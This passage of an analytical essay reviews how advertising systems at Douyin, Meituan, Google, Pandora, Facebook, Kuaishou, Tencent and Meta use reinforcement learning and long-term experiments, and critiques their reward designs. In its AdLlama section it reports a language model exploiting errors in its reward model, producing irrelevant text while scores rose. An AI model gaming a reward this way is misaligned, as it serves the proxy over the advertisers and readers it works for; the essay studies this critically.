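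These totals combine advertising income with the reward for keeping users in the session, which probably makes up most of each total. With six videos per list, an average session has about nine lists. With α at 1, staying is worth about 8 per session and advertising income less than 1, so the 20% gain could come largely from longer sessions. By the same arithmetic, a session has about five ads, each worth about 0.13, so the ad in the worked example was unusually lucrative. If the reward uses the same units as the session data, a typical ad that raised the chance of leaving by 15 points would never be worth inserting.

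The simulation is the weakest part of the evidence. Douyin's records show how people reacted to ads where the old policy placed them. If that policy mostly showed ads to people who tolerated them, a simulator built from the records will underestimate how many other users would leave. An agent could then score well by inserting ads in the situations where the simulator is wrong.

### Learning to recommend and advertise together

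DEAR cannot choose the videos in the list it receives. *Jointly Learning to Recommend and Advertise* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) adds a second agent to choose them. In the combined system, called RAM, a recommending agent picks six videos from 15 candidates, and an advertising agent much like DEAR then decides whether to insert one of five candidate ads.

There are about 3.6 million ways to choose and order six videos from 15. The recommending agent avoids comparing them all by picking one video at a time. At each step, it estimates, for each remaining video, the value of the best complete list that begins with the videos already picked followed by that one. It needs 15 estimates for the first video, 14 for the second and so on, or 75 in total.

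On a video site, the recommending agent's reward is the time that users spend on the recommended videos. On a shopping site, it would be the income from the recommended products. The advertising agent gets 1 if the user continues and 0 if the user leaves, with nothing for income. Income comes in only when RAM selects an ad, and one version of the system, RAM-l, selects the ad and position with the highest score:

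score = Q(s, a) + α × immediate ad income

α now multiplies the income, so raising it favours ads, the reverse of its effect in DEAR. The other version, RAM-n, shortlists the N options with the highest Q-values and picks the one that earns the most. Zhao and colleagues excluded future advertising income because advertisers' bids in an auction, not the platform, determine which ad wins.

This restricts what RAM can learn about steering. In the invented example of items A and B, B was less popular but made users more likely to click on a later ad. A system learns to choose B for its effect on ads only if it controls the items and is also rewarded for the later advertising income. DEAR is rewarded for that income but does not choose the videos. On a video site, RAM's recommending agent chooses them but is rewarded only for viewing time. The shopping version of RAM comes closer to meeting both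 conditions, since its recommending agent would be rewarded for any change in users that led them to buy more of the recommended products.

RAM was also tested in a simulator. The paper gives the site as TikTok, but its dataset has the same number of sessions, users and videos as DEAR's.

| System | Minutes watched per session | Lists after which users continued | Ad income per session |
|---|---|---|---|
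| Wide & Deep | 17.61 | 8.79 | 1.07 |
| Separate RL agents for videos and ads | 18.99 | 9.37 | 1.34 |
| RAM-l | 19.61 | 9.76 | 1.49 |
| RAM-n | 19.49 | 9.68 | 1.56 |

RAM did better than Wide & Deep on all three measures, so placing ads more skilfully can increase both income and viewing time. Within RAM, raising α or N still increased income but shortened sessions.

A comparison with the recorded sessions casts doubt on the income figures. Wide & Deep's simulated sessions lasted about as long as the real ones (17.6 minutes against 18.0) but earned 1.07 against 0.667. If this baseline resembles the Wide & Deep policy that Douyin was using, the simulator overstated advertising income by about 60%. The simulator also had much the same architecture as the advertising agent's network, so the two may well make similar errors.

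### Ads in Meituan's live feed

*Cross DQN* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar agent on real users of Meituan, a Chinese platform for ordering food and local services. Meituan then adopted the agent for a feed with more than 300 million customers.

Cross DQN works one screen at a time. Ads and ordinary listings arrive in two ranked queues, and the agent decides only which slots on the screen go to ads. With five slots there are 32 possible patterns. An ad can change how often people click on the items around it, so the network evaluates each pattern as a whole. The reward has three parts:

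r = ad income + service fees + η × user experience

Meituan charges advertisers for clicks and takes a percentage of merchants' orders. The reward includes both kinds of income and a user experience score, which is 2 if the user clicks and places an order, 1 if the user clicks but doesn't order, and 0 if the user doesn't click. Liao and colleagues reason that people come to the platform to find a satisfying product, so an order means that their need was met. That is often true, but an order also earns Meituan a fee, so it raises both the order income and the user experience score. If the user got there by clicking on an ad, the ad income rises too.

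Training also keeps the share of ads close to a target by penalizing the squared gap between the target and the average share across a batch of requests. Because the penalty applies only to the average, the share can vary from person to person. Liao and colleagues give the example of showing fewer ads to someone who is easily annoyed by them, "and vice versa". If the average stays near the target, showing that person fewer ads means showing more to people who are less easily annoyed.

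The live A/B test compared Cross DQN with fixed ad slots at the same overall share of ads. With Cross DQN, advertising income was 12.9% higher, service fees 10.2% higher and the experience score 9.1% higher. This is much better evidence than DEAR's, and it shows that where ads go and who sees them can matter a good deal even when the share of ads stays the same.

Fixed slots are an easy opponent, though. An offline comparison, which used a model of users' responses, included stronger ones:

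| Method | Ad income | Service fees | Experience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed slots | 0.2211 | 0.2476 | 0.8823 |
| Ranking formula without RL | 0.2372 | 0.2564 | 0.9493 |
| DEAR | 0.2391 | 0.2687 | 0.9552 |
| Cross DQN | 0.2465 | 0.2742 | 0.9703 |

The formula ranks ads and listings together by expected income, with an adjustment for the distance between ads. By itself, it achieved about 63% of Cross DQN's gain in advertising income over fixed slots and 76% of the gain in the experience score, but only a third of the gain in fees. DEAR earned barely more advertising income than the formula. Much of the live improvement may therefore have come from abandoning fixed slots, which does not require RL. The offline model's predicted gains of 11.5%, 10.7% and 10.0% were close to the live results, which is some reason to trust its comparison.

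### Spending an advertiser's budget

Xiangyu Zhao, the first author of the DEAR and RAM papers, also worked on a system that places ads on behalf of advertisers. *Multi-task Offline Reinforcement Learning for Online Advertising in Recommender Systems* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called MTORL that chooses a channel for each ad, such as search results or short videos, and decides which people are worth spending the budget on. The reward for showing an ad is the gain, such as a click or a purchase, minus half the cost, with no term for user experience. MTORL ranks people by predicted reward and advertises to those at the top, in repeated rounds, until the money or the allotted number of rounds runs out.

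"Offline" means that the model learns from a fixed set of records, as DEAR did. This avoids putting an untrained agent in front of users, where it would lose money and annoy them. Liu and colleagues consider overestimation a serious problem with this approach. Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the option with the highest estimated value, but that option may rank first only because its value was overestimated. Errors tend to be largest for options that the old policy rarely tried, and an agent limited to fixed records can't try those options to correct its estimates. Sparse rewards worsen the problem, since people ignore most ads.

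MTORL instead learns to predict sequences: which action came next in the records and what reward followed. A further training term compares pairs of user histories and favours the actions in the one with the higher total reward. On advertising records from the company Criteo, MTORL scored 0.50 on F1, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, and the best rival scored 0.43. But this test measured how well the model reproduced the channels in the records, so the higher score is not evidence that people respond better to its choices. When every model had the same budget, MTORL's average reward was 0.320 and the best rival's was 0.308.

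In the live test on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, engineers fed MTORL's numerical summaries of users into an ordinary click predictor. Over 48 hours on 1% of traffic, revenue per thousand showings rose by 0.23%. The test did not use MTORL's decisions about channels and budgets, so the result supports the model's value for prediction but doesn't show how well it works as an agent with real people.

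### What staying leaves out

DEAR scores user experience with one of two values per list, depending on whether the user stays or leaves. People who leave because they have seen enough count the same as people who leave in disgust. An ad that irritates users without driving them away does not lower the score, and someone still swiping an hour after they meant to stop counts as having a good experience.

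The condition for inserting an ad makes this omission more serious for some people than for others. If an ad does not raise a person's chance of leaving, d is 0 and any ad that earns money is worth inserting. This is true of people who don't mind ads, and also of people who mind them but find it hard to stop watching or have no other service to turn to. The reward cannot distinguish between these groups, so an agent that maximises it will give all of them as many ads as the rules allow.

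Rewarding the agent when users stay is still better than leaving users out of the reward. It restrains an agent that would otherwise fill every list with ads, and a company can record whether each user stays at almost no cost. An experiment at Pinterest showed how much a reward term for users can matter. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Ranking Utility Tuning in the Ad Recommender System*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to set the weights in the formula that ranks Pinterest's ads, choosing among 1,000 combinations for each request. They then changed the reward and compared each version with hand-set weights on live traffic.

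| Reward | Revenue | Click-through rate | Rate of clicks lasting over 30 seconds | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue plus "user value" | −0.16% (not significant) | +9.71% | +7.73% | +1.26% |
| Revenue only | +0.23% | −0.74% | −3.81% | −6.29% |
| Revenue plus clicks, equally weighted for all campaigns | −1.29% | +11.0% | +11.4% | −1.05% |

When the reward was revenue alone, the agent earned slightly more and showed ads that people seemed to find less useful, since fewer followed them up. Yang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between revenue and user satisfaction. But their "user value" is a weighted sum of the predicted chances that the user will click on the ad, stay on the advertiser's page for more than 30 seconds, and convert. Advertisers also pay for two of these, clicks and conversions. A person who scrolls past every ad and enjoys the rest of Pinterest contributes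 almost nothing to "user value". The agent was also designed to maximize only immediate reward, so later effects on the user did not count.

Other companies penalize exposure to ads directly. *Constraint-Aware Generative Re-ranking for Multi-Objective Optimization in Advertising Feeds* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese video site Bilibili, scores a list by adding the money and engagement it should bring and subtracting a penalty for exposure to ads. The penalty grows with the chance that the user sees the ad, whatever the user does next, so it can account for irritation that doesn't make anyone leave. A separate rule allows at most two ads per list. However, the formula does not tie the size of the penalty to how much people mind the ads, and a company that wanted more income could lower it.

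Meta's latest system for arranging ads and posts together does not use RL, but it makes a similar trade-off. *Towards Efficient Whole Page Ranking with One-Pass Inference* (Xu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) describes a short-video feed in which the typical page had 20 items, five of them ads. The system weighs the value of ads against the chance that users will watch other videos for at least 15 seconds or have what Meta defines as a "valuable view", and it limits the number and spacing of ads. In a randomised test, the company's business measure rose by 0.104% and watch time by 0.058%, with no detectable change in the number of sessions. A reward based on staying would count the extra watch time as a benefit to users, but the test did not measure whether users were glad of it.

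People can also tolerate ads today but gradually leave over the following months. Detecting this takes a longer experiment in which different groups see different numbers of ads. *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* (2026) describes a search platform that runs parallel arms, each showing a fixed number of ads, and notes that this number can affect how people search later. DEAR's reward covers only the current session, even though the Douyin data averaged about five sessions per user. That might have been enough to check whether people who saw more ads came back less often that month.

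## What extra advertisements cost later at Google and Pandora

An ad system might treat users better than DEAR would if its reward covered the following months as well as the current session, because people who are tired of bad ads can stop clicking on them or stop coming back. On this view, a company that looks far enough ahead will show fewer and better ads to protect its own income. The best evidence for this comes from Google.

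### Learning to ignore advertisements

Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang's *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015) examines the ads on Google's search pages. Someone who clicks on an ad and lands on a useless page becomes a little less likely to click on the next ad, even if it is good. Hohnhold and colleagues call this "ads blindness", and they call the opposite, when good ads make people more likely to click, "sightedness". Both are changes in a person's general readiness to click, and both depend on the quality of the ads the person has already seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it leads to.

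An ordinary A/B test can't isolate this learning. If one group sees more ads than another, its click rate per ad may fall at once because the extra ads are worse. Blindness then lowers the rate further over the following weeks, usually by much less. Seasons and software updates also keep changing the immediate effect, and even small changes can hide the learning. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), a summary on a Google blog, reports that the team found it basically impossible to correct for this with statistics and changed the experiments instead.

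One solution was to add a "post-period", in which both groups see the same ads after months of different treatment. Any remaining difference in clicking must come from what they saw before. However, researchers get no result until the treatment is over.

The other solution gives a reading every day. Google identified users by cookies, small files that mark a browser. Each day it drew a fresh random set of cookies from a large pool that normally saw the usual ads, and gave them the experimental ads for that day only. These newcomers and the long-term group then saw the same ads on the same day and differed only in their past:

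learned change = (click rate of long-term group ÷ click rate of newcomers) − 1

If the long-term group clicked on 1.9% of ads and the newcomers on 2.0%, the learned change would be −5%. Google tracked ten changes to its ad load and ranking this way. Users' readiness to click changed quickly at first and then levelled off, roughly along an exponential curve, and users learned at about the same speed in all ten cases.

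Each study took around three months, so even Google had only a handful of results. The team used them to build a simple model that predicts ad blindness from measures of ad quality available in a short test.

### A charge for bad advertisements

Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, break revenue into factors in a way they describe as analogous to Google's:

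revenue = sessions × ads per session × clicks per ad × cost per click

Adding ads immediately increases the number users see, but over the following weeks ad blindness makes users click on a smaller share of them. Frustrated users may also visit less, and advertisers may pay less per click if their ads stop working. A short test measures the immediate gain but misses most of the later losses.

Google built the later loss into its auction. In 2023 the US Justice Department published internal Google slides from its antitrust case against the company, and they give the long-term value of showing an ad as:

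LTV = bid × pCTR − β

Here pCTR is the predicted click-through rate, so the first part is the expected income from showing the ad once. β is a "blindness" cost. If the expected income were $0.006 and β were $0.007, Google would do better to leave the space empty.

Google changed its ad ranking in 2011 to account for an ad's long-term effect, giving more weight to whether users were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues report was good for both users and the business. The slides describe another cut, called Melting Pot. Google lost a lot of revenue at first and took several months to recover it, and users ended up searching about 0.4% more.

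This is impressive evidence that a company can profit from showing fewer ads, though the profit may not have come entirely from how users responded. According to the slides, raising β also raises the price that the remaining advertisers pay, and the two purposes are "indissociable". Higher prices may have offset some of the revenue lost by showing fewer ads.

Cai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *User Response in Ad Auctions*, turn ads blindness into a Markov decision process. The state is the user's readiness to click, the action is the choice of auction rules, and the reward is the auction's revenue. For a single ad space, the best policy amounts to scoring each ad like this:

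score = value now + γ × (future value of the user after this ad − future value after no ad)

The second term plays the same role as Google's β, except that it can also be positive. The best auction may therefore accept an ad that a one-off auction would reject, because seeing it makes the user more likely to click later. Such a system steers users toward advertisements, even if it does so by showing them good ones.

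### Twenty-one months of Pandora

Pandora, an American internet radio service, interrupts free listening with audio ads. In 2018, its researchers Jason Huang, David Reiley and Nickolai Riabov reported an experiment on these ads, which *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) also describes. Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to nine groups and kept them there for 21 months, ending in April 2016. The group with the most ads heard more than twice as many as the group with the fewest.

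Listening fell roughly linearly as the number of ads per hour rose. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads over the full experiment as a one-month test would have shown, so a company relying on short tests would have badly underestimated the loss. People seem to have drifted away, perhaps as their habits changed.

More ads also led more people to pay for Pandora's ad-free version. *Older listeners are as likely to pay to avoid ads* (Price, 2018) reports that among older listeners, subscribing was about as common a response as leaving Pandora. This weakens the argument that a long horizon protects users, because Pandora keeps the listeners who subscribe to escape the ads and can profit from irritating them even over the long run. A later experiment with more than seven million users, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, found that subscriptions settled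 within six months of a change in ad load, while listening took more than a year to settle. A six-month test would therefore capture most of the gain from annoying people into subscribing but not all of the loss from driving them away.

### Facebook without advertisements

In 2013 Facebook began giving a random 0.5% of its users a news feed with no ads, for as long as they kept their accounts. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025), in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, used this group to estimate how much ads reduce the value of Facebook to its users. In 2022 they asked 53,083 people in 13 countries whether they would deactivate their accounts for a month in exchange for a random sum between $5 and $100. A small random share of those who said yes later received a real offer, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

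The median user wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The difference of about 90 cents was not statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a loss of $3.06 a month with ads to a gain of $1.25. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that people either don't mind the ads much or get something in return, such as discovering products.

The result is precise compared with the value of Facebook as a whole, but less so compared with the income from ads. Facebook earned an average of $3.18 per user per month worldwide at the time (and $16.10 in the United States and Canada), so a loss of $3 would not be trivial. The question also concerned the value of Facebook itself, so someone who regretted buying a gadget they saw on Facebook might still want just as much money to give it up. Four of the seven authors worked at Meta, and a fifth had worked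 there during the research.

The experiment's one clear effect was that people with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook. That loss matters to the company, but it is small compared with the income from showing ads.

A newer experiment, run without Meta's cooperation, also found that the number of ads had little effect on how long people stayed. In *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) gave 1,810 American users a browser extension that hid ads for some of them. Those users had 82% of their ads removed but spent only about 6% more time on Facebook, an increase that was not statistically significant in the main analysis. The effect stayed modest over 19 weeks. On these figures, showing ads 10% more often would reduce time by less than 1%, so people would still see about 9% more ads.

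The quality of ads mattered more than their number. For another group, the extension replaced each person's ads with ones that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. Their time on the site changed little in the first six weeks but fell by 13% over 19 weeks. These results support half of the case for long horizons, since they give Facebook a strong reason to show people relevant ads but only a weak one to show them fewer.

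### When more advertisements still pay

Google's finding that fewer ads can earn more does not seem to hold generally. At LinkedIn, Yan and colleagues used Google's method to vary the minimum gap between ads in the feed. Each group that kept a fixed gap had about a million members. Showing ads closer together lowered click rates and engagement but still generally earned more after three months. The long-term effects were much smaller than the immediate ones, though most were still growing.

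*Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets* reports a 66-day experiment with more than five million users of an Android app store. Showing six ads above the search results instead of one raised revenue by 43% but reduced app installs by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. Engagement was trending downward among people who saw at least four ads per search, so the full losses may be larger, but they would have to grow a great deal to cancel the 43% gain. The paper also cites an experiment by Moshary on a shopping site, where removing ads increased sales but not by enough to replace the lost advertising income.

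The store then tried an algorithm that chose the number of ads for each search term using only recent revenue and installs. It earned about as much as always showing five ads, with about 3% more installs. Better allocation can therefore reduce the harm to users without reducing income. But these short-term measures would not show whether users were gradually giving up on the store.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 people from 15 platforms and four universities. Most thought it rare for an effect that is beneficial in a short test to become harmful in a longer one, or the reverse. Content quality was one of the exceptions, and there a longer horizon does favour users. When Facebook switched off some of its penalties for clickbait and for pages built to show ads, the affected users were more active after a month but less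 active after two years. YouTube lost 0.5% of watch time three weeks after it began demoting "trashy" videos, but had more than made up the loss after three months.

### Harms that cost the platform nothing

All these companies measured clicks, visits, time or money. A long horizon can restrain an ad system only if harm to users eventually affects one of these measures. Someone who buys a useless supplement because of an ad and never realises it is useless has no reason to click less. Someone who keeps clicking on gambling ads would count as showing sightedness. A video that keeps people watching by making them lonely would raise income in every future month, and a higher discount factor would increase the value the system assigns to it.

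Google uses changes in how often people click ads as a measure of user experience. This is reasonable when better ads cause the changes, but people might also click more because ads have become harder to tell apart from search results. Google's models predicted the effects of ad quality well, but the team found changes to the page's design much harder to model.

Some harms can look like success for a while. In the app store, people who saw more ads made up to 3% more searches, probably because they had more trouble finding what they wanted. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, warns that poor search results make people search more at first and leave later. They may never leave if they have nowhere else to go, and the app store in the experiment had over 70% of its market.

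The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) uses a different standard, whether a recommender serves people's considered, forward-looking preferences. One method it suggests is asking users directly. Long-term revenue may be a fair proxy for how well a recommender serves those preferences when users can judge what they are getting and can easily leave.

Some users also benefit less from this restraint than others. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found that about two-thirds of the daily variation in ad load on Facebook came from lasting differences between users. The average ad load was about 13%, and it was nearly two percentage points lower for users they predicted to be more sensitive to ads. One would expect this from a company that maximises income, and DEAR's reward creates a similar incentive to show more ads to people who won't leave. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues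 do not regard this as exploitation, because users in their simulations were better off with ads than with a subscription fee. But their comparison holds the quality of the other content constant, so it leaves out any effect of advertising on what the platform recommends.

Even where harm eventually reduces income, a company sees the loss only if it waits long enough. According to Sigerson and colleagues, typical tests last three days to three months, and companies usually check long-term results quarterly or annually. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra ads raise income by 10% at once, but users gradually learn to click 12% less, with about 63% of that learning done after six weeks.

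| Time since the change | Income at that point | Average income so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | +6.3% | +8.0% |
| 13 weeks | −1.7% | +2.2% |
| 26 weeks | −3.0% | −0.2% |
| 52 weeks | −3.2% | −1.7% |

The extra ads are a mistake, but they would pass a two-week test and help a manager beat the quarter's target. Removing them the next quarter would lower income at first, because users need weeks to learn to trust the ads again. YouTube's RL agent, with its window of 4 to 10 hours, could not have detected such a slow loss.

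## Training on revenue at Kuaishou and on clicks at Meta

Google penalized each ad for some of the clicks it would cause Google to lose in later months. Two more recent systems use RL to improve advertising results without such a penalty. At the video company Kuaishou, a model chooses which ads people see, and its reward is the income the company expects from showing them. At Meta, a model writes the text of ads, and its reward is a prediction of how well the text will attract clicks. Both companies tested their models on live traffic, so the evidence that they work is much firmer than the evidence for DEAR, but neither reward includes effects beyond the response to the ad.

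### An advertisement as three codes

Most advertising systems score ads from a catalogue. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (Xue, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes GR4AD, a system that instead generates an ad's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model generates a sentence.

An ordinary identifier is an arbitrary number, so it carries no information about a new ad. GR4AD uses semantic identifiers, which mostly reflect an ad's content. Kuaishou produces one like this:

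1. A model that processes text, images and video turns the ad's video, product and advertiser into an embedding, which is a long list of numbers. Ads get similar embeddings if their content is similar or if the same people tend to respond to them.
2. The company has sorted embeddings into 16,384 clusters. The first code is the number of the cluster whose centre is nearest to the ad's embedding.
3. Subtracting that centre leaves a remainder, which gets a second code in the same way from a set of 4,096 clusters.
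4. The third code, one of 1,024, comes from details such as the advertiser's account and the type of conversion that the advertiser wants.

The last step separates ads that use the same video for different purposes, such as app installations and purchases. This step and more clusters for the early codes together cut the rate at which different ads shared an identifier from 85% to 18%.

The model takes in the user's features and history and gives a probability to each code in turn:

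P(ad | user) = P(s₁ | user) × P(s₂ | user, s₁) × P(s₃ | user, s₁, s₂)

There are about 69 billion possible identifiers, too many to check. GR4AD uses beam search, which builds identifiers one code at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates at each step, for example 128 first codes, then 256 pairs, then 512 complete identifiers. If the search drops an ad's first code, it can't select that ad, however well the other codes would have scored.

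### Expected income as the reward

Kuaishou combines two kinds of training. In the supervised part, the model learns to predict which ads people responded to. Purchases count for more than clicks, and responses count for more when they come from users with a high "long-term advertising value". The weight given to a user depends on how much that user is worth to the company and doesn't measure how ads affect the user over time.

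The RL part relies on a reward model, a separate model that predicts the reward an output would earn. Kuaishou trained it on real showings to predict an ad's eCPM (effective cost per mille), the expected income from a thousand showings. An ad worth $0.006 a showing has an eCPM of $6. The training method, RSPO, takes a list of candidate ads and compares each ad i with every ad j that has a lower eCPM. Its formula simplifies to:

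loss(i) = log₂ [ 1 + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ × exp(hⱼ − hᵢ) ]

h = β × log(present probability ÷ reference probability)

The reference is the probability that the model gave the ad when it served the request. An ad's h is positive if training has since made the ad more likely, and β sets how much these changes count. The weight M is larger for pairs whose order matters more to the quality of the list. With a single pair and M at 1, the loss is about 1.9 if the more lucrative ad's h is 1 lower than the other's, and about 0.45 if it is 1 higher. Training reduces the loss by making lucrative ads more probable relative to the others. If the list came from another system, or the model has moved too far from the reference, the method drops the reference and compares current probabilities.

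Xue and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, but its horizon is a single list of ads, so GR4AD is myopic. Its reward also lacks a term for users leaving, which DEAR's reward includes. Kuaishou may well limit the number of ads elsewhere in its system, but this reward doesn't penalize showing more of them.

### A loop that never stops training

GR4AD learns continuously from live traffic. It uses positive responses as examples for the supervised part of training. For a sample of high-value users, including some who responded to nothing, it also reruns the request outside the live service, where it has time to generate more candidates with some random variation. The reward model then scores these candidates. The learner sends updated parameters to the live servers in real time, and a new ad gets its identifier within seconds.

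Xue and colleagues use predicted rewards because live responses are too few and experimenting on users would cost money. GR4AD can therefore learn to favour an ad it has never shown to anyone. If the predicted reward was too high, the company finds out only after people have seen the ad and ignored it.

Yang and colleagues trained an agent to set the weights in Pinterest's ad-ranking formula. To collect training data, they chose the weights at random for up to 0.5% of ad requests. When they instead drew weights close to those already in use, the data contained too few unusual combinations for the agent to learn from.

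Kuaishou's loop could also respond to a change in users that no single reward includes. Suppose that a run of gambling ads makes some users more likely to click on gambling ads. GR4AD's reward for showing the first ad doesn't count this effect. But the new records contain more clicks, so the reward model's estimates for those users rise, and GR4AD shows them still more gambling ads. The system would then be responding to a change that it had caused but hadn't been trained to cause. The published tests don't show whether this happens, since they compare revenue and conversions, and both would rise if it did.

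Kuaishou has fully deployed GR4AD in an advertising system with more than 400 million users. Its A/B tests compared successive versions with the older set of predictive models:

| Version | Revenue |
|---|---|
| OneRec-V2, a general-purpose generative recommender | +1.68% |
| With semantic identifiers designed for ads | +1.92% |
| With value-weighted supervised training | +2.80% |
| With RSPO as well | +3.86% |
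| With the balance between the two kinds of training set for each example | +4.01% |
| Full GR4AD, after changes to the search and to speed | +4.28% |

RSPO added about 1.1 percentage points, a quarter of the total, while two standard preference-training methods added only about 0.4 each. The conversion rate rose by 10.17%, which Xue and colleagues present as a better experience for users. Like the orders in Meituan's reward, conversions are some evidence that users benefit, but they don't show whether buyers later regret their purchases.

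### Moving from interest toward income

Xiao, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable, Scalable, and Value-Aligned Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising*, found that GR4AD's probabilities were only weakly related to income. They ranked the ads that had reached the final ranking stage once by eCPM and once by the probability that the model would generate them. On average, only 2.1% of the ten ads with the highest eCPM were also among the ten most probable. The overlap was 7.8% for the top 50 and 22.1% for the top 100.

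The paper does not give the number of candidates. If there were about 500, chance would produce overlaps of 2%, 10% and 20%. So among ads that had passed the earlier filters, the model's probabilities may have been almost useless for predicting which would earn the most.

GR4AD-X, the successor that Kuaishou described in October 2026, uses income at every stage. In training, each partial identifier gets a value equal to the average eCPM of the sampled ads that begin with its codes. During the search, GR4AD-X ranks partial identifiers by probability and by predicted value, and keeps those with the best combined rank. It chooses the first code by probability alone, because including value led to codes with few valid ads. A last step reorders the complete ads by expected income and by how far the user is likely to go toward a conversion. Before this step, the overlap in the top ten had already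 risen from 2.1% to 29.8%.

The full GR4AD-X system earned 3.07% more than GR4AD. Of that gain, 0.58 percentage points came from giving ads near the edge of a cluster more than one identifier, 1.42 from using a larger model with better information, and 1.07 from the three uses of value. If these gains compound with GR4AD's, the total gain over the older system is about 7.5%. Xiao and colleagues report revenue and computing speed for GR4AD-X but no measure of its effect on users.

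### A copy of Tencent's own system

Tencent uses a similar generative system, GPR, for ads in Weixin Channels, the video feed inside its messaging app. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GPR*, trained it in a simulation that copies the company's software rather than its users. For each request, GPR typically generates 40 candidates, and copies of the live ranking models predict what each would bring in:

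reward = eCPM + weighted average of other targets, such as predicted clicks and conversions

The training method, HEPO, also rewards the early codes in an identifier. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a smartphone but rejects an ad for a particular brand. If the only reward came at the end, that rejection would wrongly count against all phones. HEPO therefore gives an early code a small extra reward if it appears more often than the alternatives in recommendations that have succeeded with this user before. This probably makes training more efficient, but it also favours what the user has responded to in the past.

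GPR also trains on simulated future visits. For very active users, the simulation creates a new request every two hours at busy times, using the videos and articles they have just viewed. This helps GPR keep up with users' changing interests, but it doesn't train GPR to change those interests, because each simulated episode normally ends when the system has chosen one ad.

Tencent's main measure is gross merchandise volume (GMV), the total value of goods sold. The first version of GPR raised GMV by 2.11% and costs, presumably advertisers' spending, by 3.29%. Replacing a simpler training method with HEPO added another 0.70% to GMV and 0.36% to costs. In the first test, the most active users were only 0.50% more likely to buy after seeing an ad, but their GMV rose by 3.68%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPR was showing them higher-value ads. If so, it led these users to spend more without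 buying much more often.

### Learning to write from pairs of ads

Meta's Text Generation tool suggests new versions of an ad's text to advertisers, who can run up to five versions at once. The tool's first model, released in November 2023, was trained to imitate selected rewrites. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its successor, AdLlama, which was trained with RL starting from a language model with 7 billion parameters.

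They needed examples in which only the wording differed. Advertisers had long used another Meta feature to try out several human-written texts for one ad, with the same image, title and targeting. Jiang and colleagues took texts that people had seen at least 2,000 times and formed about 7 million pairs, marking the text with the higher CTR as preferred. A reward model learned to give each text a score r, such that:

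P(text 1 beats text 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 0.5 means about a 62% chance. The reward model picked the winner in about 57% of the pairs it had not seen.

That is only slightly better than chance, but the labels were noisy too. Suppose two texts have true click rates of 3.0% and 3.3%, and each is shown 2,000 times. Because of random variation, the better text would get more clicks only about 70% of the time, so even a perfect judge would score about 70% on such pairs. A judge that is right slightly more often than chance can still be useful when training uses it on millions of examples.

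Ads with the same targeting may still reach different people. Meta's feature automatically tests texts and favours those that do well, and Jiang and colleagues don't say that it assigned people to texts at random. If one text reached people who were already more likely to click, their extra clicks would raise the reward model's score for its wording.

AdLlama learned by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of RL that limits how much each update can change the model. It writes a new version y of an advertiser's text x, gets a score, and adjusts its probabilities to increase the average of:

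r(x, y) − β × KL(π, π_ref) − α × length(y)

The KL term (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities, π, have moved from those of a fixed reference model, π_ref. This penalty keeps AdLlama close to ordinary ad writing, where the reward model's scores are most reliable. The length penalty counters the model's tendency to write texts that are too long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.1 and α is 0.005. A text with a score of 1.8, a drift of 6 and a length of 120 tokens (words or parts of words) has a net reward of 0.6. A text with a score of 1.5, a drift of 4 and a length of 60 tokens has a net reward of 0.8, so training favours it despite its lower predicted appeal.

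Despite the penalties, the text became irrelevant or repetitive as training went on, even though the reward model's scores kept rising. Jiang and colleagues attributed this to overoptimisation, in which AdLlama exploits errors in the reward model. They compared saved versions of AdLlama using a small number of human judgements and a second reward model trained on different data, and picked a version from before the decline.

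### Thirty-five thousand advertisers

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or an improved version of the imitation model. The main result covers clicks on and views of all the ads these advertisers created to prompt an immediate action, counted in Facebook's mobile feed.

Advertisers with AdLlama had a 6.7% higher click-through rate (p = 0.0296), roughly 3.3% instead of 3.1%. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval for the relative gain from under 1% to about 13%. Comparing total clicks and views without adjusting for differences between advertisers gives a gain of 13%. An improvement is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

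Advertisers using AdLlama also created 18.5% more ad variations (19.9 each on average versus 16.8) for about the same number of ads. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions more. The extra variations also make the main result harder to interpret, because Meta's delivery system favours the versions that perform best and might have found better ones in a larger set even if AdLlama's texts were no better on average.

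The test measured benefit to advertisers. Jiang and colleagues describe the higher CTR as a substantial improvement in return on investment, but they don't report sales or what advertisers paid. They report little about the people who read the ads beyond how many clicked.

### Meta's system since the test

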